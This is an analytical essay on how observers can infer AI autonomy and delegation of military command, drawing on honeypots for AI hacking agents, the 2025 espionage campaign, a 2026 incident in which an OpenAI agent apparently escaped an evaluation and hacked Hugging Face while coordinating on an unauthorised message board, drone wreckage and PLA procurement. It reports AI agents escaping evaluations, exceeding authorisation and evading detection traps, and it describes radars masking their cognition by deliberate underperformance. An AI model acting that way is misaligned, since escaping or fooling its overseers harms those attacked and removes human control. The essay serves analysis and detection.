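In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, totalling more than 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently outplayed the humans but had difficulty with deception and persuasion, so it owed its success mainly to strategy. Strong moves combined with unconvincing talk might therefore be a better sign of a machine than either alone. But many human players are also better at tactics than at talking, and the language models of 2026 are far more persuasive than Cicero was.

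### A trap for AI hackers

The victim of a cyberattack can examine a record of what the attacker did, down to fractions of a second. Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, runs a honeypot, a deliberately vulnerable server, to attract attackers and find out how many are AI agents. Most are scripts that repeat fixed commands, and a few are people.

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes a server that distinguishes AI agents from scripts and people. The server displays instructions meant for a language model, which ask for something that takes a little understanding, such as answering a simple question. A script can't do this, and a person needs several seconds to read the instruction and type a reply, whereas the AI agents tested typically replied within 1.7 seconds. Reworr and Volkov count a visitor that follows the instruction as a potential AI agent, and one that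 does so quickly as a confirmed agent.

Both steps are necessary. Most scripts also respond within 1.7 seconds, so speed alone can't distinguish them from AI agents. In one session, a visitor followed the instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, which suggested that the visitor was human.

Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* lists 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential AI agents and three confirmed ones in its latest published counts, with data into December 2025. If the planted instructions wrongly picked out one interaction in a million, they would produce about 17 false detections, more than the 14 potential agents found. The second test is therefore important, but "confirmed" means only that a visitor passed both tests, and nobody has traced the operators and asked whether they used AI.

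The counts probably also miss some agents. An agent may ignore the instructions or wait before replying, and Reworr and Volkov note that attackers pursuing better-protected or state-level targets may use methods the server can't detect. Agents can also learn to avoid traps. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the model behind an attack, reports that one hacking agent recognised 97 percent of a set of honeypots when its instructions described what to look for, and 19 percent when they didn't.

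### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. It had detected the campaign in September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Anthropic's coding tool, and Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. At the campaign's peak the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than people can type commands.

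The request rate was too high for a person to have directed each step by hand, but an ordinary script can be just as fast, so the rate alone did not show that an AI was choosing the steps. Anthropic could tell more because it ran the model and could examine the operators' instructions and the model's responses. The organisations under attack had no such access, and neither would a rival trying to judge a foreign headquarters.

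Anthropic also reported that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each operation, for example to approve moving from exploring a network to breaking into it. If so, AI did most of the work, but humans still approved the most important decisions. An outsider who judged delegation by the share of work that was automated would have overestimated how much authority the attackers had given to AI.

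### What Hugging Face could tell about its attacker

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its network. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described thousands of actions spread across many short-lived computing environments. The company used its own AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events.

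Hugging Face inferred that the attackers' software was probably built on a framework for security research. It could not tell which language model the software used, but thought it might have been a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an openly available model without restrictions.

Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the attacker was its own AI, which had broken out of an evaluation, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. Three outside researchers then spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and that OpenAI's agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

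Hugging Face was right that a machine had carried out the attack, and right about its autonomy. The clue about security research also fitted an evaluation. But the company had written as if an outside attacker were using a model for his own ends. A state hit by such an attack would most want to know whether the other government had ordered it. In this case, even a very detailed log of the agents' actions did not show whether they had gone beyond what their developer intended, and the company found out only because OpenAI disclosed it.

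Agents that leave less evidence are also hard to trace. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports on volunteers who search websites for the odd names that agents give themselves and the phrases they reuse. By September, the volunteers said they had found likely agent activity on at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a school chemistry class. Much of this lacked independent confirmation, and the volunteers had not linked most of the sites to any company.

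### Testing whether a radar optimises

A cognitive radar adapts to what it has learned about its targets, for example by changing the signal it transmits or how long it watches each target. In *Identifying Cognitive Radars*, Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2019) ask how an aircraft could tell whether the radar tracking it is cognitive. They borrow a method economists use to check whether a shopper's purchases fit any consistent set of preferences.

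The aircraft varies its manoeuvres and records how the radar adjusts. Each pattern of manoeuvres is a probe, which works like a list of prices for the different ways in which the radar can spend its effort. The radar's response works like the quantities it buys, and its budget is 1. With two kinds of effort, this means:

(price 1 × quantity 1) + (price 2 × quantity 2) ≤ 1

The radar is maximising a utility if it always chooses the best response its resources allow, by some fixed measure on which more effort is better. The observer doesn't need to know that measure. Afriat's theorem, from economics, shows that such a measure exists exactly when the choices never contradict each other. With two probes, the radar contradicts itself if it picks response A when its resources also allowed B, and later picks B when A would have used fewer resources.

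Take two probes with prices (1, 2) and (2, 1), and two radars that always spend the whole budget:

| | Response at prices (1, 2) | Response at prices (2, 1) | Cost of the other response, at either probe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First radar | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | Pass |
| Second radar | (0, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | Fail |

At each probe, the first radar's other response would have exceeded its budget, so its choices don't conflict. It chooses whichever kind of effort uses less of the budget. The second radar chose (0, 0.5), which used 1 unit of its budget, when (0.5, 0) would have used only 0.5, which implies that it preferred (0, 0.5). At the other probe it did the reverse, so no fixed measure can explain both choices.

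Passing the test with only two probes is weak evidence that a radar optimises. A radar that divided its whole budget at random would fail only if, on both probes, it put too much into the kind of effort that uses more of the budget per unit. The chance of that is one in three for each probe, or one in nine for both, so a random radar would pass eight times in nine. A pass is only 1.125 times as likely from a radar that optimises as from one that chooses at random. A radar that responded to both probes with (⅓, ⅓) would also pass, without adapting at all. The test becomes informative only with more probes, which give an inconsistent radar more chances to fail.

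Even a long series of passes would show only that the responses fit some kind of optimisation. A skilled human operator who adjusted the settings sensibly would also pass, and economists originally developed the test for human consumers. It is also risky to infer a human operator from a failure, since a computer following crude fixed rules might fail too.

Measurement errors can make a consistent radar appear to contradict itself. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore add a statistical version of the test, and a way to choose manoeuvres that limits one kind of test error while minimising the other. A later overview, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), extends the approach to testing whether several radars are coordinating their responses. Such coordination is closer to command, which involves directing many units together,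 but a human control centre can coordinate radars too.

### How a radar can mask its adaptation

The test assumes that the radar responds as well as it can. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that a radar could deliberately respond less well if its operators know about the probing. The group took up this idea in *How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2021) and developed it in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2022). The radar chooses the responses that make the observer most likely to classify it as non-cognitive, while keeping its loss of performance within a set limit.

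How much performance the radar must sacrifice for this disguise depends on the probes. Suppose the radar in the example values the total amount of effort it gets from its budget, whichever kind it is. If a unit of each kind uses (1, 2) units of budget at one probe and (2, 1) at the other, its best responses give it a total of 1 each time. To produce a contradiction, it would have to shift so much of its budget to the kind that uses more per unit that it lost at least a third of this total at both probes. With (1, 1.1) and (1.1, 1), losing about 5 percent would be enough, because the two kinds would use nearly the same budget per unit. An observer who can make strongly contrasting probes therefore forces the radar to sacrifice more than one who can make only mild probes. *Meta-Cognition. An Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Cognitive Radars* (2022) finds that a small sacrifice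 in performance can greatly disturb what the observer infers.

Both papers on masking leave open what happens when the observer knows that the radar may be using it. The observer might then treat a failure as possible evidence of deception, and the radar's designers would have to allow for that. Two governments watching each other for signs of delegation would probably be in this situation from the start.

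### Applying these tests to command

An analyst checking a chess player for cheating has an engine stronger than the player and can see the whole board and every legal move. In war, nobody can calculate the best response to a blockade, and an outsider doesn't know which options or reports the other side's staff had. The closest equivalents to chess are narrow technical problems, such as which interceptor to fire at which incoming missile. An analyst might calculate the best answer and check how often a rival's batteries match it. But a high score would show only that a computer had worked out the allocation, possibly as advice to an officer.

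Chess also provides many decisions. Regan is comfortable with 50 positions and prefers 100 for the screening test, usually from four games. A busy air-defence unit might make that many decisions in a few weeks of war, but no government will make that many about nuclear retaliation.

The honeypot and the radar test don't need a stronger player, because the observer chooses what the other side has to respond to. A military could similarly use a decoy that image-recognition software takes for a missile launcher but a person would recognise as a fake. If the rival keeps attacking such decoys, software is probably identifying its targets and nobody is checking them carefully. That would be evidence of effective delegation, at least of target identification, even if an officer formally approved each strike. But the rival might instead have poor images or be firing at everything that looks suspicious,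 so the observer would need to set out ordinary decoys for comparison. Like jamming a rival's nuclear command links, this would be too dangerous in peacetime, so it suits a war already under way.

A military could also measure how its own officers behave with and without AI. *Cheating in Online Chess (Part 1)* describes an experiment that divided 24 strong players into those who played alone, those who used an engine throughout and those who could ask for its advice three times. A staff college could divide officers in the same way and add a group in which the AI system decides alone. Analysts who see only the resulting orders would then try to say which group produced them. This would replace some of the guessed likelihood ratios with measured ones. The measured ratios would describe the college's own officers and software, and a rival's might behave differently.

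## Drones, wreckage and radio links

A government can sometimes recover a rival's weapons from the battlefield. Engineers who take apart a crashed drone may find a processor, some sensors and perhaps a radio. To conclude anything about command from these parts, an analyst has to infer that they gave the drone a certain capability, that the military used that capability, and that an AI system therefore has a role in command. Each inference can be wrong even if the ones before it are correct.

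A drone whose hardware could run target-recognition software still can't recognize targets if the software is missing or doesn't work where the drone flies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, gives the example of Maven, whose image recognition initially relied on training data from the Middle East and Afghanistan. It was of little use for following refugee movements in Ukraine at the start of the Russian invasion, so the training data had to include satellite images of Ukraine as well. An engineer who examined only the computers could not have told whether the software had been trained on those images.

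The second inference fails if a person chose the target, even though the drone could have done so. The third fails if people planned the whole operation and the drone chose only which truck to hit.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people comes from Libya's civil war. In March 2020 the UN-recognised government, with Turkish support, began an offensive against the forces of the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar. A year later, the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya (United Nations, 2021) wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a small quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. The panel added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without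 requiring data connectivity" with their operators.

The word "or" in this wording means that ordinary combat drones may have made the attacks. The panel also wrote that the weapons "remotely engaged" the troops, which may mean that operators guided the weapons or only that the weapons struck from far away. A drone programmed to attack without a link may still have had one. The panel gave no source for its sentence about the programming, and for the Kargu-2 it referred readers to a one-page infographic. Its main concern was who had broken the arms embargo, and Turkey's supply of the drone mattered to that question whichever mode the drone flew in.

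The press took notice in late May 2021, after Kallenborn wrote about the passage in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He wrote that "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be the first known case involving AI, as quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’*. Some headlines also used "may", including Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) and Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*. Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* presented the autonomous attack as fact.

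Corrections followed within days. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) pointed out that the panel had not said for certain that such systems killed anyone. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, told The Verge that the Kargu-2 was "open to being used in an autonomous way" but that "we don't necessarily know if it was" (article reprinted in Rešlová, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*). He also noted that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, so it was hard to say which weapon had caused which casualties. In the same article, Kallenborn said that the panel's report "heavily implies" the use of machine learning.

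Turkey and the manufacturer denied the claim. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said an operator had to press a button for the drone to attack, according to EurAsian Times. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said the Turkish armed forces had an unambiguous procedure for giving the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. In Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021), unnamed Turkish military sources confirmed that Kargu-2s had been used in Libya several times, but said the drones flew themselves only as far as the target area, where operators decided whether to strike.

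All of these people had reason to deny an autonomous attack whether or not it happened, so their denials are weak evidence. STM also has a commercial reason to advertise autonomy. STM (2025) released a video in which six Kargus divide themselves between a mock vehicle and a mock group of soldiers. In an STM press release the same year, Güleryüz called a new version that homes in on radio signals "fully autonomous". The advertising and the denials can both be true, because the drone may have autonomous capabilities that were not used in Libya. The panel's sentence about programming is similarly ambiguous, since it could describe the autonomous mode that Al-Monitor says the Kargu-2 has even if nobody in Libya switched that mode on.

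Better evidence would have had to come from the drones' radio traffic or their memory. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* argues that the panel relied on testimony and social media, having had to work mostly from a distance because of the fighting and the pandemic. It is hard to see how anyone who had not intercepted the drones' communications could tell that they were flying fully autonomously. Jamming might have provided a test, but the jamming that the panel describes in this offensive was directed at Haftar's drones. Kargu-2s were likely in Libya, and it is fairly likely that they could attack without a link. One of them may have chosen its own target, but there is little public evidence that it did.

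### The V2U in Ukraine

In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service, which had wreckage to examine, published a list of components from the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could search for and select targets using AI. Espreso reported that the drone's computer was a Chinese Leetop A203 built around a Jetson Orin, a small module from the American company Nvidia. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025) lists a Japanese light sensor, a rangefinder and a solid-state drive among the drone's other parts.

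A Jetson Orin can run image-recognition models on board, but it is a general-purpose part. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* reports that Nvidia called the modules consumer-grade products for students, developers and start-ups. The cheapest versions cost about $199 and $299 when they were announced in 2022, according to dev.ua. The V2U's ability to act autonomously depends on how well its models have been trained, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*.

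The computer may also be used for navigation. Ukrainian intelligence assumed that the V2U navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. They found only one satellite-navigation module in the drone, which Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* describes as a likely sign that Russia had given up on satellite navigation because of Ukrainian jamming. Matching camera images to a map takes computing power, so a drone might carry a fast chip for navigation alone.

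The drone also contained a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia’s AI-powered V2U strike drone* explains that a Russian operator could use the mobile network to watch the drone's video and steer it by hand. The V2U could therefore attack under human control, whatever its other capabilities.

Some reports claimed more than the drone's parts could show. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast* stated that the computer and processor let the drone engage targets without human intervention. A later article, Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons*, called the drone "essentially impossible to jam" because of its autonomy. That follows only if the drone needs no link. When an operator is steering it over the mobile network,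 jamming the network would cut him off, and the drone's next action would depend on its software.

No trial of a V2U under jamming seems to be public, and nobody seems to have publicly revised the stronger claims about it. Ukrainian intelligence may know more than it published, particularly if it could read the solid-state drive. Ukrainian intelligence also has a reason to show that foreign components make Russian weapons more dangerous, because it wants other governments to cut off the supply.

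### Why a missing link matters more than a fast chip

Kallenborn's strongest sign of autonomy is a recovered drone with no means of receiving commands, and the V2U did not show this sign. It would have been stronger evidence than the fast processor, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose engineers examine 100 drones that select their own targets and 100 that people pilot remotely. They find a fast processor in 95 of the first group and in 60 of the second, since piloted drones also use processors for navigation and tracking. Finding a fast processor then multiplies the odds that a drone selects its own targets by only about 1.6.

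Wreckage with no radio receiver is rarer, but it is stronger evidence that the drone selected its own targets. Perhaps only 20 of the 100 self-selecting drones have no receiver, since most militaries want to be able to call a drone back. A remotely piloted drone can't work without one, so the engineers would fail to find it only if, for example, the explosion had destroyed it. If that happens in 1 of 100 cases, the likelihood ratio is 20.

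Finding a link is much weaker evidence against autonomous targeting than finding no link is for it. In this example, 80 of the self-selecting drones and 99 of the piloted ones have a receiver, a ratio of about 0.8. The V2U's modem therefore hardly lowers the probability that it can select its own targets.

Engineers also have to look for a fibre-optic link as well as a radio. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. Such a drone may contain no radio receiver and keeps flying under jamming, but a person controls it until it hits.

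### Drones that keep attacking under jamming

If a drone carries on after the defender jams its radio link, nobody is steering it by radio, but a person may still have chosen its target. The drone may be following a programmed route to fixed coordinates, like a slow cruise missile. Or its operator may have locked its seeker on to the target while the link still worked. The seeker then keeps the target in the centre of the camera image and steers towards it.

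The explanations are easier to tell apart if the target moves. The table shows what each kind of drone would do if a defender jammed its radio link during an attack on a truck, assuming its navigation still works.

| Kind of drone | The truck stays put | The truck drives away | The truck is gone, but another is nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted by radio | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Piloted through a fibre-optic cable | Hits | Can follow the truck | Can attack the other truck |
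| Programmed to fly to fixed coordinates | Hits | Hits the empty spot | Hits the empty spot |
| Locked on to the truck before the jamming | Hits | Can follow the truck | Usually misses |
| Selects its own target | Hits | Can find the truck again | Can attack the other truck |

If the truck doesn't move, four of the five drones behave identically, so most successful attacks under jamming provide little evidence about autonomy. An attack on a different truck is much better evidence, because only the self-selecting drone and the one on a cable can do that, and engineers can tell those two apart by looking for the cable. But a defender rarely knows which truck the drone was originally meant to hit.

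Selecting a target doesn't require AI either. In the 1980s, Israel developed the Harpy, a drone that circles for up to nine hours and dives on any radar it detects. It follows a fixed rule rather than a trained model, and could attack another radar if the first switched off.

Jamming can also change how autonomously a drone acts, which is what it is supposed to test. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes "last mile" autonomy, which lets a drone finish an attack by itself. Some weapons with this feature always make the final choice of target, within limits that people set beforehand, while others use it as a fallback when they lose contact with the operator. TAF Drones, a Ukrainian company, sells a module that it says keeps targeting accurate after communications fail or while the target moves. A drone with such a fallback might need human approval while its link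 works and act without review once the enemy starts jamming. An observer who saw it attack under jamming would be right that it was autonomous at that moment, but the jamming would have caused that autonomy.

### The same drone with different settings

Kallenborn's point that lethal autonomy may be just a setting applies to all four degrees of delegation, which may differ only by a single value in a configuration file. A drone that recognises a truck might only mark it on the operator's screen, wait for the operator to approve an attack, attack after ten seconds unless the operator cancels, or attack immediately.

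If engineers recover a drone's settings file intact, they learn only how that drone was set on one flight. Its owner may use different settings near cities, which seriously limits what wreckage can show.

Aircraft can change in the same way. Wood and colleagues describe a test in which the German company Helsing put its Centaur software on a Gripen E fighter and gave it full control in simulated combat against a Gripen flown by a person. A human supervised from the cockpit, so a photograph would have shown an ordinary crewed fighter.

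Even the people operating a weapon may not know what one of its settings does. After an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would take a deliberate human step. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, in a second friendly-fire incident the officer directing the battery ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, and the system fired automatically. He either hadn't known that it would or had forgotten, and a foreign analyst with a complete set of captured launchers would have been no better informed. The Patriot's software followed fixed rules, so this was not delegation to AI, but it shows how a change of mode can remove human approval while the people in charge believe it is still required.

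### From weapons to headquarters

Even proof that a rival's drones choose their own targets would be weak evidence about how far it has delegated command to AI, because officers may have decided where, when and why to send them.

Jamming is also a confounder, because an army whose drones keep losing contact with their pilots has a strong reason to make the drones autonomous, whatever its generals think about AI in headquarters. If autonomous drones are used by 50 of every 100 militaries that have delegated operational decisions to AI, and by 40 of every 100 that haven't, the likelihood ratio is 1.25. An analyst who sees a rival using such drones should then raise the estimated chance that it has delegated these decisions from, say, 20 percent to about 24 percent.

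Conversely, ordinary weapons are not a sign that humans are in command. An AI system that planned a whole campaign could carry it out with artillery, piloted aircraft and decades-old missiles. Fragments of the Tomahawks that hit the school in Minab would have looked the same whether an analyst or Maven had picked the target. The computers that choose the targets would be more useful to capture, but they usually stay well behind the front. One exception may be Titan, a truck that Palantir builds for the US Army to run AI targeting software without a connection to the cloud. Wood and colleagues class it as decision support. A rival who captured one would learn what the software could recommend, but not whether officers ever rejected its recommendations.

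## What a military buys

The computers in a rival's headquarters are hard to capture, but its military often advertises publicly for suppliers, and other countries can read these notices in peacetime. Much of the public work on them comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University that collects the procurement notices of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The notices show in some detail which AI tools Chinese units want, but much less about whether people or software make the decisions, because a headquarters that lets software give orders can buy nearly the same equipment as one that only uses it for advice.

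### How analysts classify the notices

A PLA unit that wants a program to recognise ships in satellite images may publish a request describing what it needs. Companies bid, and the unit may later publish an award notice that names the winner and sometimes the price. These documents show what the unit wanted and what it ordered, but not whether the program worked or whether anybody uses it.

Analysts have to find the notices that concern AI. In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) searched 18,354 public equipment contracts from 2020 for 14 broad terms such as "intelligent" and "unmanned". They found 523 matches and discarded 180, partly because "learning" also matched contracts for military education. That left 343 contracts, or 1.9 percent of the total.

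CSET's later studies also use a language model. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) compared a keyword search of project titles with a model's classification of each notice, and a person settled any disagreements. Their broad definition of "AI-related" includes data collection and any hardware that may enable AI, and their title keywords include "server" and "data". A rising count of "AI-related" purchases may therefore have little to do with command.

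Translation adds further doubt. Fedasiuk and colleagues note that Chinese defence engineers often conflate the terms for unmanned and autonomous systems, which is the distinction that matters for delegation. In notices about space, the Chinese term for "target detection" can mean finding something to attack or simply detecting an object.

### What the notices leave out

Fedasiuk and colleagues collected 66,207 notices of all kinds from eight months of 2020. About a quarter were confidential or secret, and for these they had a title but few details. The most sensitive projects probably never appeared. Among the 343 AI contracts, those that listed a price averaged $240,000, and the largest was $3 million. The awards that McFaul and colleagues collected for 2023 and 2024 averaged about $256,000. A contract of that size might pay for a prototype but is unlikely to pay for the command system of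 a theatre of war.

In-house development also leaves little public evidence. If programmers at a military university write the command software, the only public trace may be an order for computers. A military can delegate a decision without buying anything, by changing a setting in software it already has.

Some projects announced in these notices are never completed. In the 2020 collection, 2,845 notices recorded a modification or a cancellation, and other projects presumably failed without an announcement. Many more recent requests have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA is experimenting and expects some projects to fail.

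The public notices are also a biased sample of what the PLA buys. The PLA seems to publish them partly to attract commercial companies that have not worked for the military before. Such companies can supply translation, image recognition and data analysis, but the software that releases a missile is more likely to come from an established arms manufacturer under a secret contract. The public record is therefore probably least complete for the purchases that would reveal most about delegation.

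### What the PLA has asked for

Of the 343 contracts in the 2021 study, 121 were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, 63 for intelligence and surveillance, and only 15 for command and control. Few of those 15 were described in much detail, and those that were seemed designed mainly to support human decisions rather than replace them. One buyer wanted software to help a ship's commanding officer keep operating with fewer people after casualties. Another ordered a "decision-making model" for battalion and company commanders, along with software for human-machine teaming.

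Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) later published a much larger study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, which drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. It covers decision support, targeting, surveillance, communications, cyber operations and what the PLA calls the cognitive domain, which includes propaganda and deepfakes. They presented the work to a wider audience in *China's AI Arsenal*, published in Foreign Affairs in March 2026.

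The paper does not give a count for each category, because many requests were too vague or covered several tasks, so readers can't calculate what share concerned command or whether that share is growing. Outsiders also can't easily check the findings. The requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues omit references to individual ones because of their sensitivity, though they invite readers to ask.

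The decision-support requests cover strategic, operational and tactical decisions. At the strategic level, PLA units wanted software to combine news, social media and business data to predict political tensions, unrest and natural disasters. One request was for a system to predict "the future direction of such events". At the operational level, at least one request was for a tool to help commanders plan responses to major international and domestic events. At the tactical level, units asked for software to match intelligence from several sources to a target's location, and for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles.

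A strategic forecasting tool could matter a great deal even if it never gives an order. If a model assesses an American exercise as the probable start of an attack, China's leaders may decide to go to war based on that assessment. Probasco and colleagues therefore suggest that the United States may have to rethink how it sends diplomatic and military signals.

American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, selecting a weapon and a time, engaging, and assessing the damage. Most of the targeting requests concerned the first three steps, and a few concerned the last. They mostly omitted the fourth and fifth, which include the decision to strike. This is consistent with the PLA keeping that decision for humans, but also with it developing those two steps in secret.

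More recent requests involve language models. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe one from August 2025 for a system that would use a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to translate, answer questions, write documents and analyse flight paths. Another unit wanted a DeepSeek model in a command-and-control system for groups of unmanned vehicles. The second request sounds closer to delegation, but the model could either choose the vehicles' targets or only turn an officer's typed instruction into routes.

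### Leaders who distrust their officers

The three CSET researchers also give a reason to expect delegation in China. In a Foreign Affairs article, summarised in The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, they argue that China's leaders distrust their own chain of command and fear being overwhelmed in a fast-moving conflict. AI could anticipate an enemy's movements and compensate for the PLA's limited combat experience. The American military requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", whereas the PLA may be tempted to substitute AI for weak officers.

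Spelled out as a prediction about delegation, the argument runs:

1. China's leaders think that their officers make poor decisions.
2. They think that an AI system would make better ones.
3. They can choose whether officers or AI systems decide.
4. They will therefore tend to move decisions from officers to AI systems.

Probasco and colleagues cite a 2024 article by Bresnick, not the procurement requests, as evidence that the leadership distrusts its officers. This first premise may be true, but the requests don't confirm it, because militaries that trust their officers also buy decision support, as the United States did with Maven.

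Some of the surveillance requests are slightly more relevant. One was for a tool to screen thousands of people's online activity for signs of gambling and other behaviour, and another was for software to score "personnel" by the dangerous websites they had registered on. It is unclear whether these people were soldiers. If they were, the requests suggest that the PLA worries about their loyalty and exposure to blackmail, which is different from doubting their tactical judgement.

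A military without combat experience also lacks combat data, which weakens the second premise. According to The Decoder, the PLA is short of many of the datasets it would need, such as the electromagnetic signatures of various radars and weapons. A model trained on the PLA's exercises and simulations might repeat its officers' mistakes. But the argument only requires leaders to believe that a machine decides better, and they can overestimate it.

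But leaders who distrust their officers may be even less willing to rely on an AI system, which they can't interrogate or punish and which an enemy might deceive. They also have to trust whoever wrote the software, and they have good reason to worry about a small contractor whose program can move missiles. Private companies won 61 percent of the AI contracts in the 2021 study, and most of these companies had fewer than 50 employees. Fedasiuk and colleagues also cite earlier CSET research in which PLA officers and defence engineers feared that AI could make Chinese command systems more vulnerable.

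Both conclusions could be correct if they concern different decisions. The leadership might let software make decisions that battalion commanders used to make, while reserving for itself every decision about widening the war. It might also use AI to take decisions away from junior officers without delegating them to a machine. A general in Beijing who can see every unit on a screen no longer has to rely on a colonel's judgement. Command would then be more centralised but still human, and the military would have bought much the same sensors, networks and software as if it had delegated command to AI.

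Distrust of officers may do more than formal delegation to give software control in practice. If a captain who already feels under suspicion knows that his superiors receive a report each time he refuses a strike the software proposes, he will probably approve nearly everything, even though no leader decided to delegate. An order for software that reports refusals to a higher headquarters is therefore worth noticing. But a careful military might order the same software to find out whether its officers are really checking the proposed strikes.

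### American purchases seen from Beijing

A Chinese analyst who studied the United States in the same way might conclude that Washington has decided to let software choose whom to kill. The analyst could cite the contracts for Maven, the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour and the cuts to the civilian-protection teams.

The Chinese analyst's conclusion would go beyond the evidence, because none of this shows that the American military has removed anyone's authority to refuse a strike. An American who finds that conclusion unfair should be equally cautious about inferring the same of the PLA from a list of its requests.

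Total spending on AI would not show how far a military has delegated command to it. Fedasiuk and colleagues at CSET estimated in 2021 that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, which they judged to be roughly on a par with American spending. They reached that figure by applying AI's 1.9 percent share of contracts to the PLA's equipment budget of about $86 billion. Even if one country spent twice as much as the other, the difference could be entirely maintenance software and satellite imagery.

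Published strategies are weaker evidence than contracts. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, for example, may be read by contractors, Congress and foreign governments. A general ambition to adopt AI quickly is compatible with all four degrees of delegation. To learn about command, a Chinese analyst would have to look for a change in who must approve what, and then for orders and training that put the change into effect.

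Official language is also easy to misread from abroad. According to The Decoder, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has told the Pentagon to take a "wartime approach" to internal blockers. The Decoder mentions the instruction in connection with slow procurement, so the blockers are more likely officials who hold up purchases, though a suspicious reader might take them to be officers who hold up strikes.

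The Pentagon's public dispute with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, may be more informative because it concerned limits on military use. By early March 2026, the US government had classified the company as a supply-chain risk. The three CSET researchers called this concerning and argued that national security required closer partnerships with AI companies.

A military may object to a supplier's limits on its AI even if it doesn't plan to delegate command. Suppose a contract forbids using the supplier's model to fire weapons without human approval, and the defence ministry demands that the clause be deleted. A ministry that planned to delegate would have an obvious reason to demand this. One that intended to keep humans in charge might also object, because it doesn't want a company to decide what the armed forces may do or to cut off a system during a war. If 90 percent of ministries that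 plan to delegate would fight the clause, and 60 percent of the others would too, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. An analyst who had put the chance that the ministry plans to delegate at 20 percent should then raise it to about 27 percent.

The classification itself could also have misled a Chinese analyst. It suggested that the American military would stop relying on Claude, but around the same time Claude was reportedly suggesting targets in Iran as part of Maven. Replacing software that thousands of people use takes time, and a military that drops one supplier can get a similar model from another.

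### Purchases that would be evidence of delegation

The purchases that attract the most attention are often the least useful for judging delegation, because a military with humans firmly in charge would also want advanced chips, language models and data centres. McFaul and Bresnick report hundreds of requests from 2023 to 2026 for advanced American-designed hardware. In one, a PLA laboratory sought sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling.

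An analyst would learn more from a purchase that changes what happens when no person gives approval. The table uses invented figures for 100 militaries that have delegated the decision to fire in a missile war to AI and 100 that haven't. It assumes the analyst can see everything they buy.

| Purchase | Of 100 that delegate | Of 100 that don't | Likelihood ratio | Probability of delegation, starting from 20% | Why a military with humans in charge might buy it |
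|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 95 | 90 | 1.06 | 21% | Research, intelligence, office work |
| Language models for headquarters | 90 | 80 | 1.1 | 22% | Translation, drafting, advice |
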